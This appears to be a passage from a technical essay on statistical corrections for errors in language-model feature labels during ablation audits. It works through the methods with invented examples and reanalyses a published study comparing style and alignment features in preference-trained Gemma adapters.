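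Egami and colleagues developed their method for labels that are the outcome of a regression, but in an audit the label is the explanatory variable. They prove that it extends to a wider class of estimators, and for average effects the adaptation is simple. A category's average effect is the total effect of its members divided by their number, and the auditor can correct both sums with the same $\tilde{t}_i$:

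$$\hat{\mu}_{style} = \frac{\sum_i \tilde{t}_i\,\delta_i}{\sum_i \tilde{t}_i}.$$

Take an invented audit of 1,000 features, each ablated singly. The labeller called 200 of them style, with an average effect of 4.0, and the other 800 have an average of 1.0, so the labelled difference is 3.0. Coders check 20 random features with the style label, each of which represents 10, and 40 without it, each of which represents 20. They agree with the labeller on 55 of the 60, which need no correction. The other five are:

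| Feature | Label | Reference label | Effect | Features it represents | Change in number of style features | Change in total style effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | style | other | 1 | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| B | style | other | 3 | 10 | −10 | −30 |
| C | other | style | 9 | 20 | +20 | +180 |
| D | other | style | 5 | 20 | +20 | +100 |
| E | other | style | 7 | 20 | +20 | +140 |
| Sum | | | | | +40 | +380 |

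The number of style features rises from 200 to 240, and their total effect rises from 800 to 1,180. Their average effect is therefore 4.9. The remaining 760 features have a total effect of 420 and an average of 0.55, so the corrected difference between the averages is 4.4.

The attenuation factor in this sample is 18/20 + 37/40 − 1, or 0.825, so a correction for random errors would have given only 3.0 / 0.825, or 3.6. The rest of the gap is there because the style features the labeller missed have an average effect of 7, while those it caught average about 4.2.

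However, the whole correction depends on five features. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, give a variance formula for samples drawn separately from several groups. Written for a total, it is

$$\mathrm{Var} = \sum_h N_h^2\left(1-\frac{n_h}{N_h}\right)\frac{s_h^2}{n_h},$$

where group $h$ has $N_h$ features, of which coders checked $n_h$, and $s_h^2$ is the variance of the checked features' contributions to the correction. Here it gives a 95% range of roughly 3.1 to 5.7. The range includes 3.6, so 60 checks can't establish that the errors are selective. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 800 features without the label, where one more or one fewer miss would shift the estimate noticeably.

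The next table compares the methods. All of them treat the human labels as correct, so none corrects for mistakes that the coders and the labeller both make.

| Method | Human checks needed | What it assumes about errors | Corrects selective error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the sample | none | independent, with an average of zero | only the random part of the labeller's answers |
| Formula of Battaglia and colleagues | false-positive rate | random and rare | no |
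| Inverting the confusion matrix | full table of counts | random within each category | no |
| Calibration | individual features | random, given the true category | no |
| Multiple imputation | individual features | the imputation model is right | yes, if the model includes the effect |
| Maximum likelihood | individual features | the error model and the distribution of effects are right | yes |
| Prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning | individual features with known selection probabilities | nothing | yes |

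The last row looks best for an audit that uses single ablations, because the auditor controls how features are selected but can only guess what form the errors take.

Egami and colleagues tested how well their method, design-based supervised learning, works with few human labels. They used a language model's labels to estimate how common various categories were in 17 text datasets. In a misinformation dataset, the model labeled about 78% of texts correctly, but its estimate of the share containing misinformation was off by 9 percentage points. The 95% interval contained the true share less than 1% of the time. With 100 human labels, design-based supervised learning removed the bias, and the interval contained the true share 96% of the time. The method's typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone. On datasets where the model was less accurate, the two errors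 were almost equal.

### When human labels alone do better

An auditor can also discard the automated labels and compute the estimate from the human-checked features alone. Adding the automated labels reduces the estimate's uncertainty only if they are accurate enough.

In a simple random sample, the uncertainty about how many features belong to a category depends on the variance of $t_i$ if the auditor uses only human labels, and on the variance of $t_i - l_i$ if the auditor uses the labeller's output directly as the prediction. For the 2B alignment labels, these variances are 0.141 and 0.153, so using DeepSeek's labels this way would make the estimate slightly less precise than ignoring them. For the 2B style labels, the variances are 0.215 and 0.096, so using the labels would make the estimate much more precise.

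Training a model on the checked features avoids most of this problem, because the model learns how much weight to give the label. If $r$ is the correlation between the labeller and the coder, the variance falls to $1-r^2$ of its value with human labels alone. At 2B, 300 checks would give the same precision as about 375 with human labels alone for alignment, where $r$ is 0.45, and about 720 for style, where it is 0.76. The gain is smaller with a small sample, because the model has to learn the weight from the same few checks.

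Wang and Li observed the same pattern with recent models. They had GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B label news sentences, possible hate speech and reports of protests, and used 100 to 450 human-labelled texts for correction. On the hate-speech and protest data, using any of the three models' labels directly as predictions gave larger errors than using human labels alone. When they first trained a model on the human labels, the errors were smaller in all nine combinations of dataset and model.

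Wang and Li's main finding is that researchers should keep the labeller's probabilities. A labeller that assigns a 51% probability to "style" and one that assigns 99% both give the label "style", and storing only that label discards the difference. Wang and Li asked each model for the probability of every category, then compared regressions that used these probabilities with regressions that used only the most likely category. Without human correction, the probabilities gave more accurate results in only five of the nine cases, but with correction they did so in all nine. They reduced the typical error by 3 to 21% when used directly, and by 1 to 4% after training. On the news and protest data, this reduced the number of human labels needed by about 6 to 12% at small budgets. An auditor can get the same benefit by changing one line of the labeller's prompt.

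Correction doesn't always bring the estimate closer to the truth. On the protest data, the corrected estimates had larger typical errors than the uncorrected ones for all three models, because the correction added noise that was larger than the labels' bias. But a researcher who skips the correction can't tell whether the bias is that small, and doesn't have a valid interval for the estimate.

The largest test is less encouraging. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 language models. For 2,361 hypotheses, they checked whether regressions on the models' labels and on human labels led to the same conclusion about statistical significance. They averaged the error rates for hypotheses with and without an effect in the human data. This average was 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest.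 With GPT-4o's labels, 26% of the hypotheses with no effect in the human data showed a significant one. Among those with an effect, 32% lost significance and 4% changed sign.

These figures don't carry over directly to audits. The labels were the outcome variable in the regressions, the models are older than those Wang and Li used, and a change from just significant to just not significant counted as a wrong conclusion. Wrong conclusions were most common near the significance threshold, but they also occurred far from it. One task had a 50% risk of wrong conclusions even though its labels had an F1 score of 0.93.

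Baumann and colleagues found no correlation between agreement among human annotators and the risk of a wrong conclusion. They conclude that high human agreement doesn't justify automated labelling. That advice is sound, but this test is weak evidence for it because the researchers had removed items on which annotators disagreed. In many tasks, the remaining labels therefore agreed perfectly, which left little variation in agreement for detecting a correlation.

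They also compared 21 ways of using human labels, combining three ways of choosing the texts for people to label, three ways of using the human labels, and, where language-model labels were involved, three ways of choosing the model. Replacing the model's labels with human ones where available barely helped, and false positives stayed at 30 to 38%. An auditor who only fixes the mistakes found in a sample of 300 would do no better, since tens of thousands of labels would stay unchanged.

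Design-based supervised learning and a related method sharply reduced false positives, and the related method brought them down to about the intended 5%. But the two methods missed real effects up to 60 percentage points more often than mixing human and language-model labels did. With 100 human labels alone, the false-positive rate was about 10%. With 1,000, human labels alone led to wrong conclusions in about 20% of cases overall, fewer than any method that used a language model. Adding a strong model's labels reduced the overall risk of a wrong conclusion only when there were very few human labels.

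Results from Egami and colleagues and from Wang and Li seem to contradict this, because corrected labels beat human labels alone in their tests. One reason may be that Baumann and colleagues scored yes-or-no verdicts on significance, while the other two measured how far the estimates were from the true value. Baumann and colleagues also split tasks with up to 48 categories into yes-or-no questions, so many categories must have been rare, and a model trained on 100 human labels learns little about a rare category. For an auditor, the size of the effect and its interval matter more than the verdict. It still makes sense to calculate the estimate from human labels alone too, since this needs no further data. If the corrected interval is no narrower than the one from human labels alone, the automated labels have contributed nothing.

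### What a set ablation needs

Ferrao and colleagues measured one total per category, so their results provide no $\delta_i$ for these formulas. An auditor with only such totals has two options, both of which require new ablations.

The first is to measure the checked features one at a time. The auditor only has to measure features on which the labeller and the coder disagree, since the others need no correction. For the 9B style set, these are the 44 misses and 5 false positives. The auditor starts with the whole style set switched off, then also switches off one missed feature and records how much further the loss rises. For a false positive, the auditor switches the feature back on and records how much the loss falls. The auditor then multiplies each change by the number of features it represents and adds the results to the original total to get an estimate for the correctly labelled set.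 Both runs use the same prompts, so even a small change in loss is measurable.

Measuring the changes with the rest of the set turned off accounts for how each feature interacts with the set, but not for how the corrected features interact with one another. This gap is serious for the 9B model, where each checked feature represents about 55 features and the correction would more than double the size of the set. The method is safer when the labeller has made few mistakes.

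The second option is to apply multiple imputation to the list itself. The auditor estimates each feature's probability of belonging to each category, draws a complete list from these probabilities, and ablates the sets on that list. The auditor then repeats this with new draws. Twenty draws with three ablations each take 60 runs per model, far fewer than ablating every feature individually. Because the auditor ablates each set as a whole, the results include all the interactions among its features.

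However, if the probabilities depend only on the label, the new lists will be worse than the original. At 2B, a feature with the alignment label has a 55% chance of being an alignment feature, and one without it has a 10% chance. A list drawn from these two probabilities is about the right length, but only 34% of the features on it belong there, compared with 55% on DeepSeek's list. Averaging over many such lists doesn't help, because they all have about the same share of features that don't belong.

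The draws can correct the estimate only if they use information about each feature's effect, as in ordinary imputation. The auditor could use how often and how strongly the adapter steers the feature, or the gradient of the loss, which gives a rough effect for every feature at once without ablating any of them. The auditor can then use the coders' reference labels to compare these rough effects between features that the labeller caught, missed and wrongly included, and draw the lists accordingly. If the rough effects predict the real ones poorly, some of the dilution will remain.

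## Bounds and stress tests when human checks are too few

The corrections above need reference labels for a few hundred features, drawn at random from those in the audit. An auditor may have only a few dozen, or reference labels from a different autoencoder, or none when judging someone else's study. A single corrected estimate would then be mostly guesswork, but the auditor can still calculate a range for the true difference, or work out how inaccurate the automated labels would have to be to overturn the conclusion.

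### Bounds from the labelled data alone

When there are two groups and the labelling errors are random, the errors shrink the measured difference between the groups on average, so it is a lower bound on the true difference. The economist Christopher Bollinger derived an upper bound in 1996 from the fact that a category cannot explain more variation than there is. If the true difference were very large, the effects of individual features would vary more than the auditor observes.

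Let $D$ be the labelled difference (taken as positive), $q$ the share of features with the label, and $V$ the variance of the effects over all features. The true difference $\Delta$ then satisfies

$$D \;\le\; \Delta \;\le\; \max\{\,qD + (1-q)R,\;\; (1-q)D + qR\,\}, \qquad R = \frac{V}{q(1-q)D}.$$

When fewer than half the features have the label, the first expression in the braces is larger. It describes an extreme case in which all the labeller's errors are false positives and the category explains all the remaining variation.

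In the earlier invented audit of 1,000 features, the 200 features with the style label had an average effect of 4.0, and the others averaged 1.0, so $D$ is 3 and $q$ is 0.2. If the effects have a standard deviation of 3, then $V$ is 9, $R$ is 9 / (0.16 × 3), or 18.75, and the upper bound is 0.6 + 15, or 15.6. Without human checks, the auditor knows only that the difference is between 3 and 15.6. If a few features with huge effects raised the standard deviation to 10, the upper bound would be 167, which is too high to be useful.

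Even rough knowledge of the error rates can narrow the bounds a lot. If the auditor is sure that at most 30% of the labelled features and 5% of the others are in the wrong group, the attenuation factor is at least 0.65 and the upper bound falls to 4.6. *Misclassification in Difference-in-differences Models* (2022) uses a cap on misclassification in this way. The range equals the ordinary estimate when the cap is zero and widens as the cap rises. An auditor who takes the cap from another autoencoder should set it high, because DeepSeek's recall for style fell from 73% to 34% between the 2B and 9B models.

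Both bounds assume random errors. Bollinger, in *Misclassification in binary variables*, adds that classical instrumental variables do not remove the bias from misclassification, which is why the sample-splitting method overcorrects with yes-or-no labels.

### Bounds that allow selective errors

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, do not assume that errors are random. They require only limits on how often the labeller is wrong, preferably from a validation sample. For a regression, they let each unit's probability of belonging to the category take any value from 0 to 1 that respects those limits. They then search by computer for the values that give the smallest and largest results.

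Suppose ten features have the style label, with effects of 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 and 16, and the auditor knows that at most two of them are mislabelled. The average of all ten is 4.0, but the correctly labelled features average 2.0 if the two strongest are mislabelled and 5.0 if the two weakest are.

Nearly half of that range comes from one feature. If a coder confirms that the feature with an effect of 16 belongs to style, the lowest possible average rises from 2.0 to 3.4. An auditor who can afford only a few checks should therefore start with the features that have the largest effects. (This needs single ablations, because a set ablation does not show which features those are.)

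### Tipping points

Tipping-point analysis starts from the conclusion and asks how large the effect of the missed features would have to be to reverse it. Suppose a labelled set has $n$ features with an average effect $E$. Of these, $F$ are false positives with an average effect $y$, and the labeller has missed $M$ features that belong in the set. Let $T$ be the average that the category would have to reach for the conclusion to change. If effects add up, the missed features would need an average of

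$$x^* = T + \frac{n(T-E) - F(T-y)}{M}.$$

Take an invented honesty set of 200 features with an average effect of 2, against an average of 10 for style. The labels are about as good as the 2B alignment labels, so 90 of the 200 are false positives, which here have no effect, and the labeller missed another 100 honesty features. Then

$$x^* = 10 + \frac{200 \times 8 - 90 \times 10}{100} = 17.$$

The 110 honesty features that the labeller caught average 3.6. The missed ones would have to average nearly five times that for honesty to matter as much per feature as style. If the labeller missed more features, the required average would be lower, but never below the style average of 10, because the missed features have to offset the weaker caught ones. To compare a category with all other features instead of with style, the auditor sets $T$ to the average over all features.

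The auditor can also use Farahat's formula for selective errors, set the true difference to zero, and solve for the gap between caught and missed members. If the false positives are not selective, this gives

$$d_1^* = \frac{D}{\kappa_1}.$$

Such a sign reversal occurred in the job postings. In the tenth of the postings where remote work was most common, those the model marked as remote paid 3.6 log points less than the rest. With a $\kappa_1$ of 0.61, the sign would be wrong if the remote postings the model missed paid more than about 6 log points above those it caught. The missed postings paid 11.5 log points more, and remote jobs actually paid 5 log points more than non-remote jobs.

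A tipping point is useful only if the auditor can judge whether the missed features are likely to reach it. Farahat looked for properties that predict a miss. Among comparable remote postings, the model missed 45% of the shortest fifth and 63% of the longest fifth, and the longest paid more. An auditor with a few dozen examples of missed features could check whether the adapter steers them more often than the caught ones. If it does, the missed features could plausibly reach a tipping point that is only slightly above the average of the caught features.

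If nobody has read any unlabelled features, the auditor has to try several assumptions about the number of misses and their effects. Farahat did this for the San Diego job advertisements that Battaglia and colleagues had studied. If misses were random and as common as false positives, false positives would have caused 97% of the bias. If there were twice as many misses, and missed jobs paid more than caught ones by half the true gap, misses would have caused 58% of it.

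### Relabelling features on purpose

An auditor can deliberately add label errors and measure how the results change. Guo and colleagues randomly moved 5, 10 and 20% of their features to one of the other four categories and repeated the analysis. They recorded the share of variance in brain activity that only semantic features explain. They also recorded the rank correlation between the brain regions where different kinds of semantic feature were expected to matter and the regions where they did matter.

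| Labels moved | Variance explained only by semantic features | Correlation with expected regions | Labels wrong, if 19% were wrong at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.048 | 0.72 | 19% |
| 5% | 0.044 | 0.69 | 23% |
| 10% | 0.041 | 0.66 | 27% |
| 20% | 0.035 | 0.58 | 34% |

Semantic features ranked above the other categories throughout, so modest random errors do not change the ranking. But the 0.048 in the first row already comes from mislabelled data, since the students who checked the labels disagreed with GPT-4 on about 19% of features after reweighting. If those errors are random, the true figure is higher.

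Moving 20% of the labels is also a milder test for semantic features than it sounds. They make up 41% of all features and receive only a quarter of those moved out of each other category, so newcomers make up just 8% of the semantic set after the 20% round. By comparison, the students rejected 18% of the original semantic set. Newcomers would make up a much larger share of a rare category. If honesty held 2% of features and four other categories held the rest, moving 5% of the labels would make the honesty set 39% newcomers. A better test moves features between categories in the proportions that human checks have found.

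### Extrapolating back to perfect labels

If adding errors to the labels lowers an estimate along a smooth curve, the auditor can extend the curve back past the original labels to estimate the value with no errors. Kuechenhoff, Mwalili and Lesaffre (2006), in *A general method for dealing with misclassification in regression*, turned this idea into a method called MC-SIMEX (misclassification simulation and extrapolation).

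The method needs an estimate of the misclassification matrix $\Pi$, whose entries give the probability of each label for each true category. It has four steps:

1. Choose several amounts of extra error $\lambda$, such as 0.5, 1 and 2, where 1 means as much error again as the labels already have.
2. For each amount, relabel the data at random with the probabilities in $\Pi^\lambda$. The labels then have the total error $\Pi^{1+\lambda}$.
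3. Repeat the analysis on many such relabelled datasets and average the estimates.
4. Fit a curve to the averages and read off its value at $\lambda = -1$, where the total error is $\Pi^0$, or none.

The results of Guo and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the semantic share without label errors. Suppose all errors spread evenly over the five categories. An error rate of $p$ then multiplies the contrast between categories by $1 - 5p/4$, which is 0.76 for the original 19% and 0.75 for the added 20%. Moving 20% of the labels therefore weakens the contrast by about the same factor as the original errors did, and moving 5 or 10% has about a quarter or half that effect. Moving 20% lowered the semantic share from 0.048 to 0.035, a loss of about a quarter. If the original errors caused the same proportional loss, the share without any errors would be about 0.065.

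A log-linear curve, $\exp(\gamma_0+\gamma_1\lambda)$, fitted to all four points gives 0.064, and a quadratic gives 0.068. With the 14% disagreement that Guo and colleagues state, the curves give 0.059 and 0.061. These figures come from four rounded numbers and an extrapolation about as long as the range of the data, so they indicate only the direction and rough size of the bias.

Küchenhoff, Lederer and Lesaffre (2006), in *Asymptotic Variance Estimation for the Misclassification SIMEX*, tested MC-SIMEX on simulated data with 1,000 units and only 50 checks per true category. In one test, a fifth of the outcome labels were wrong and the true coefficient was 1. Ignoring the errors gave an average estimate of 0.57, while MC-SIMEX gave 0.90 with the quadratic curve and 0.97 with the log-linear one. The correction also raised the standard error from 0.13 to 0.23 or 0.27, and it worked less well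 when the regression included another variable related to the misclassified one.

Lederer's *mcsimex* documents a ready-made function in the statistics program R that suits regressions on single-feature effects. For set ablations, the auditor has to write the loop, but the method has the advantage of not needing a separate effect for each feature. The auditor relabels the features, ablates the new sets and extrapolates the effect per feature. With three amounts of error, ten relabellings for each amount and three ablations per relabelling, this takes 90 runs.

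It also makes sense to draw new prompts for each run. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much each connection in GPT-2 small affected the model's output, and found that these effects vary widely from one input to the next. If every run uses the same prompts, the spread of the results reflects only differences in the labels, so the estimate looks too certain.

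MC-SIMEX adds errors at random within each true category, so it assumes that the original errors are random in the same way. In Farahat's job postings, where most of the bias came from which postings the model missed, a test with random errors would have revealed only about a third of the bias. An auditor can test for selective errors by making features with large effects more likely to lose their label, and increasing this tendency until the conclusion changes.

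### A second model, confident labels and random sets

Many studies try to show that their labels are good enough without more human work. As one of the usual checks, Guo and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus relabel 200 of the features that GPT-4 had sorted. The kappa between the two models was 0.84 overall and 0.87 for semantic features, compared with 0.78 between GPT-4 and the students on semantic features. Agreement between the models was also higher on syntactic and lexical features. The models may share some mistakes, although errors by the students would produce the same pattern.

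Chen and colleagues prove that any pattern of agreement between models is compatible with a category making up any share of the texts, from zero to 100%, unless there is outside evidence of how accurate the models are. In their example of shared errors, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 labelled 1,000 texts that experts had judged for toxicity. All three models missed the same 14.2% of the toxic texts, where independent errors would have produced about 4.5%. All three also flagged the same 4.3% of the harmless texts, against an expected 0.3%. Current models make fewer mistakes, but they still learn from much of the same text and may get the same features wrong.

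Repeating the labeling with a second model can rule out that a result depends on quirks of the first, and it can show that labels are bad. If two models disagree on 10% of yes-or-no labels, their error rates must add up to at least 10%. The auditor needs a few human checks to learn something from their agreement. Suppose both models apply the honesty label to the same 1% of all features, and human coders check a random 60 of these labels and confirm them all. By the $3/n$ rule, at least 95% of these labels are probably right, so honesty features probably make up at least 0.95% of all features.

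The auditor should store each model's answers separately, because they can give narrower bounds than the number of votes per text. In the toxicity data, where the true share was 65%, the bounds were 50% and 71% with the separate answers and 35% and 73% with only the vote counts.

Keeping only confident labels tests whether the result depends on features that were labelled with low confidence. Guo and colleagues kept the 78% of features for which GPT-4's confidence exceeded 0.8, and the share of explained variance from semantic features rose from 52% to 54%. This makes it unlikely that low-confidence features drive the result, but the remaining labels could still be wrong. If 19% of all labels are wrong, removing the 22% with lower confidence would eliminate the errors only if nearly nine in ten of the removed labels were wrong. If half of them were, about 10% of the remaining labels would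 still be wrong.

Dropping features with doubtful labels also changes what the auditor is measuring. If features that are easy to describe have unusually large or small effects, an estimate based only on the features labeled with high confidence will be biased for the whole category, even if all their labels are correct. A few human checks on each side of the confidence cut-off would show whether confidence predicts label accuracy, but not whether the dropped features have the same effects as the ones kept.

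Comparison with matched random sets tests whether removing any large group of features would do similar damage. Guo and colleagues matched some random sets to the semantic set on size and others on total activation variance. Matching on variance is the stricter test because semantic features are more active than average. They make up 41% of features but account for 52% of the variance, and a random set needs about 55% of all features to match their variance. Even so, removing a variance-matched random set lowered the explained variance by only 0.06, compared with 0.14 for the semantic set.

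Neither the number of semantic features nor their activity therefore explains the whole effect. But the comparison cannot show that the features have their effect because they are semantic. If GPT-4 mislabeled some features as semantic and those features share some other property, they could also do more damage than random ones. The comparison probably also understates the difference, because a random 55% of all features includes about 55% of the semantic ones. For a small category such as honesty, the auditor can avoid this overlap by drawing the random sets from outside the category. When ablating an adapter, the auditor should match the sets on how often and how strongly the adapter steers each feature, because the features' own activity matters less there.

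If labelling errors are random and effects roughly add up, the errors make a labelled set more like a matched random set. An honesty set that clearly does more damage than its random matches therefore passes the test despite its wrong labels. A set that does no more damage may still contain honesty features that matter, diluted by features that do not.

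## Judging a finished audit: the honesty and style result reworked

Ferrao and colleagues did check whether labelling errors could explain their result. They assume that every false positive has no effect at all, so that the measured rise in loss comes entirely from the correctly labelled features. The average effect of those features is then the published effect per feature divided by the precision. The alignment labels are less precise than the style labels, so the correction raises alignment more and narrows the gap:

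$$\text{corrected ratio} = \text{observed ratio} \times \frac{P_{align}}{P_{style}}.$$

This lowers the ratio of style to alignment from 36.8 to 21.7 at 2B and from 4.83 to 3.11 at 9B. Ferrao and colleagues call this a worst case and conclude that the finding is robust.

The reported ratio of 4.83 does not match the paper's ablation results. Ablating 1,889 style features raised the loss by 0.75, and ablating 2,920 alignment features raised it by 0.21, which gives a per-feature ratio of 5.5. Rounding in the losses could only put that ratio between 5.3 and 5.8. Using 5.5 instead of 4.83 gives a corrected ratio of 3.6, so the reported figure makes the paper's case look weaker than it is.

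Even for false positives, the assumption also isn't the worst case. It treats them as inert in both sets, which favors alignment in the alignment set and style in the style set. If the style set's false positives instead have the same average effect as the rest of that set, the ratio at 9B is 2.9. The analysis also leaves out recall, which is a bigger problem.

### Adding the features that the labeller missed

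A claim about style features covers all of them, including those that DeepSeek V3 left out of the style set. The validation table gives a rough count of these missed features. Multiplying the size of a set by its precision estimates how many features it correctly includes, and multiplying that number by the sample's ratio of false negatives to true positives estimates how many it missed.

| Labels | Features in the set | Caught | Missed |
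|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, alignment | 11,143 | 6,140 | 5,460 |
| 2B, style | 15,391 | 14,350 | 5,200 |
| 9B, alignment | 2,920 | 1,550 | 630 |
| 9B, style | 1,889 | 1,550 | 2,970 |

At 9B the labeller missed about 3,000 of 4,500 style features. Suppose that effects add up, that false positives do nothing, and that the missed style features do nothing either. The rise of 0.75 is then spread over all 4,500. Suppose also that the missed alignment features resemble the caught ones, so that leaving them out doesn't change the alignment average. The two averages are

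$$\text{style: } \frac{0.75}{1{,}550 + 2{,}970} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{-4}, \qquad \text{alignment: } \frac{0.21}{1{,}550} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{-4},$$

and their ratio is about 1.2. If the missed alignment features were 1.8 times as strong as the caught ones, the gap would close completely.

The opposite assumption, that the missed style features resemble the caught ones and the missed alignment features have no effect, favours the paper's result. The style average then stays at 4.8 × 10⁻⁴, the alignment average falls to about 1.0 × 10⁻⁴, and the ratio is 5.0, close to the uncorrected figure.

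| Assumption | Ratio at 2B | Ratio at 9B |
|---|---|---|
| labels are correct | 36.8 | 5.5 |
| false positives do nothing | 21.7 | 3.6 |
| false positives and missed style features do nothing | 16 | 1.2 |
| false positives and missed alignment features do nothing | 41 | 5.0 |

The ratio of 1.2 depends on how one scales up the sample. DeepSeek put 11.5% of all features at 9B in the style set, but only 9.3% of those in the sample. Applying the sample's miss rate to the features without the style label gives about 2,300 missed style features instead of 3,000, and a ratio of 1.4. The 1.4 is probably the better estimate, but with 300 checks per category, its 95% range is about 1.0 to 1.9.

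The result also depends on one person's reading of "formatting". If a second coder had rejected half of the 44 features that only the author called style, the recall at 9B would be 51% and the ratio in the third row would be 1.8. But the author read only explanations, so features whose explanations don't mention their stylistic effect would be missing from the count.

At 2B the labels leave much less room for doubt. To match style's average effect per feature, the 11,600 alignment features would need a combined effect of about 2.05. The ones the labels caught have a combined effect of only 0.05, so the 5,460 they missed would have to account for the other 2.0. Each missed feature would then need, on average, about twice the effect of an average style feature.

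The paper's losses make this hard to believe. At 2B, the loss is 5.45 with both labelled sets switched off and 6.99 without the adapter, so everything outside the two sets accounts for only 1.54. If effects are additive, the missed alignment features could account for 2.0 only if other features worked against the training objective, or if DeepSeek had labelled many influential alignment features as style. The second is limited because the style labels at 2B are 93% precise.

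The same calculation is inconclusive for the 9B model. Features outside both sets account for 1.99 of the adapter's total improvement of 3.63. The missed style features would supply about 1.4 of that 1.99 if they were as strong as the caught ones, but they could also supply none of it, with other features accounting for the full amount. Ferrao and colleagues could test this by switching off the 44 missed features in their sample along with the style set.

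### Which set is switched off first

All these ratios use the rise in loss when one set is turned off and the other is left on. But turning off the alignment features raises the loss far more when the style features are already off. The published losses also give a second ratio, which measures each set's effect as the extra rise in loss when it is turned off after the other.

| How the effects are measured | Ratio at 2B | Ratio at 9B |
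|---|---|---|
| other set on | 36.8 | 5.5 |
| average of the two situations | 10.2 | 3.1 |
| other set off | 6.2 | 2.5 |

The labels are the same in these rows, yet the ratio at 2B falls by a factor of six, a larger change than any in the previous table. Neither condition is the correct one, because each can distort the result. Features that can stand in for each other look unimportant when the other set is on. When it is off, the model is already performing badly, and the loss function may exaggerate further damage. The average over both orders is a reasonable summary, but the range is more informative.

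The two problems can also combine. If we start from the last row and treat false positives and missed style features as inert, the ratio is 2.7 at 2B and about 0.6 at 9B, so an alignment feature would matter more than a style feature at 9B. The calculation is rough because the correction assumes that effects are additive, and the measurement shows that they aren't. Even so, style stays ahead under every combination of these assumptions at 2B, but not at 9B.

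How far effects depart from additivity seems to depend on what is in the set. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, switched subsets of 16 active features on and off and fitted a model that added up the individual effects. The model left some variation unexplained in all 57 settings, but often little. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), removing a group of eleven attention heads in GPT-2 small did almost twice the damage that their separate effects predicted (1.30 against 0.67). The group contained backups that take over when the main heads fail. The effects of removing a random group of the same size were roughly additive.

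The published ablations don't show whether style and alignment features compensate for each other or whether any two large sets would interact as strongly under this loss. Ablating two random sets of the same sizes would have helped distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't include that test.

### Features that do damage whatever they mean

Random sets would also show how much of the style effect is due to style. In the frozen 2B model, the features labelled style are 23% of all features but carry 46 to 53% of the total activation on three benchmarks. In the 9B model, they are 12% of features and carry 16 to 21%. Ferrao and colleagues conclude that the style features at 2B are central to the model's computation and mixed up with much else. If so, switching off the adapter's changes to them might do great damage for reasons that have little to do with style.

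Studies with proper controls show that this is a real risk. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tried to stop three models, including Gemma-2 9B, from reproducing personal data by pushing against a single feature. In 17 of 36 combinations of model, layer and type of data, the probability of the data fell enough to look like a success. Only one of the 17 still passed when the data also had to fall in the model's ranking of likely tokens, and both effects had to be at least five times those of random pushes of equal size. At one layer of Gemma-2 9B, all 20 random directions from the same autoencoder suppressed names more than the selected feature did. The loss in the preference-training audit is also built from log-probabilities, so it could have the same problem.

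The result can depend on where in the text the researchers intervene. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, changed features that predicted wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Changing these features in the question and answer options shifted the model's preference between right and wrong answers slightly more than changing random active features did (0.19 against 0.15). At the last token of the prompt, changing them shifted the preference less than changing random ones did (0.15 against 0.24).

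Sometimes a selected set of features easily passes a comparison with random sets. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removing nine selected features cut accuracy on one task from 100% to 18%, while removing random sets with similar activity left it at 94% on average across 20 sets. The style set might do as well, but we can't know without running the same test.

The style set could have a larger effect than even a matched random set because many of its features respond to particular tokens, whether or not those tokens concern presentation. Cho and colleagues found that features of Gemma-2 2B that respond to a single word do more damage than random features of similar activation strength, including among the quarter with the weakest activations. Many features for punctuation, brackets and list markers also respond to particular tokens. An auditor could test this explanation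 by comparing style features with equally token-specific features about content, such as names or numbers.

### Retraining without the style features

After the ablations, Ferrao and colleagues ran an experiment that doesn't rely on the effect per feature. They trained new adapters that could not use any feature labelled style. They then tested all the adapters on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and AlpacaEval 2.0. For AlpacaEval, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the models' answers with reference answers, and the win rate adjusts for length.

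| Model | Adapter | Loss | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | standard | 2.58 | 56.10 | 7.05 | 0.98% |
| 2B | without style features | 3.90 | 60.13 | 1.97 | 2.93% |
| 9B | standard | 2.46 | 62.08 | 0.00 | 0.20% |
| 9B | without style features | 2.62 | 62.80 | 18.57 | 5.57% |

The 2B losses support the paper's account. The new adapter, trained without the style features, achieved only 70% of the original improvement, so it could not fully replace them. At 9B the new adapter achieved 96%. Switching off the style features after training had raised the loss by 0.75, but training without them raised it by only 0.16. The original 9B adapter used those features, but training could achieve nearly the same improvement without them.

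The new 9B adapter may still have used style to reach the same loss, because the mask covered only the style features that DeepSeek had labelled, which by the author's reading are about a third of the total. Something similar may have happened at 2B. In all three published examples, the feature that the retrained adapter steered most has an explanation about statistical and mathematical notation, which could also count as formatting.

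TruthfulQA scores rose by 4 points at 2B and by 0.7 at 9B. The paper gives a margin of 1.7 points for the standard 2B score, so the gain at 9B is too small to interpret. The gain at 2B may come from less damage to the model, which is a simpler explanation than freedom from style. The standard adapters do severe damage, and many of their answers run words together without spaces, whereas the retrained 2B adapter changes the loss less. This explanation works less well at 9B, where the two adapters reach nearly the same loss.

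The GSM8K score fell from 7 to 2 at 2B but rose from 0 to 19 at 9B. Ferrao and colleagues suggest that style features are entangled with reasoning in the smaller model but only interfere with it in the larger one. The difference in activation shares fits this idea, but the scores also depend heavily on design details. An earlier 2B adapter, which used a different autoencoder and could push features below zero, reached almost the same loss (2.60) and scored 44 on GSM8K. Since changing the autoencoder and constraint can move the score by 37 points, a drop of 5 is weak evidence about the role of style.

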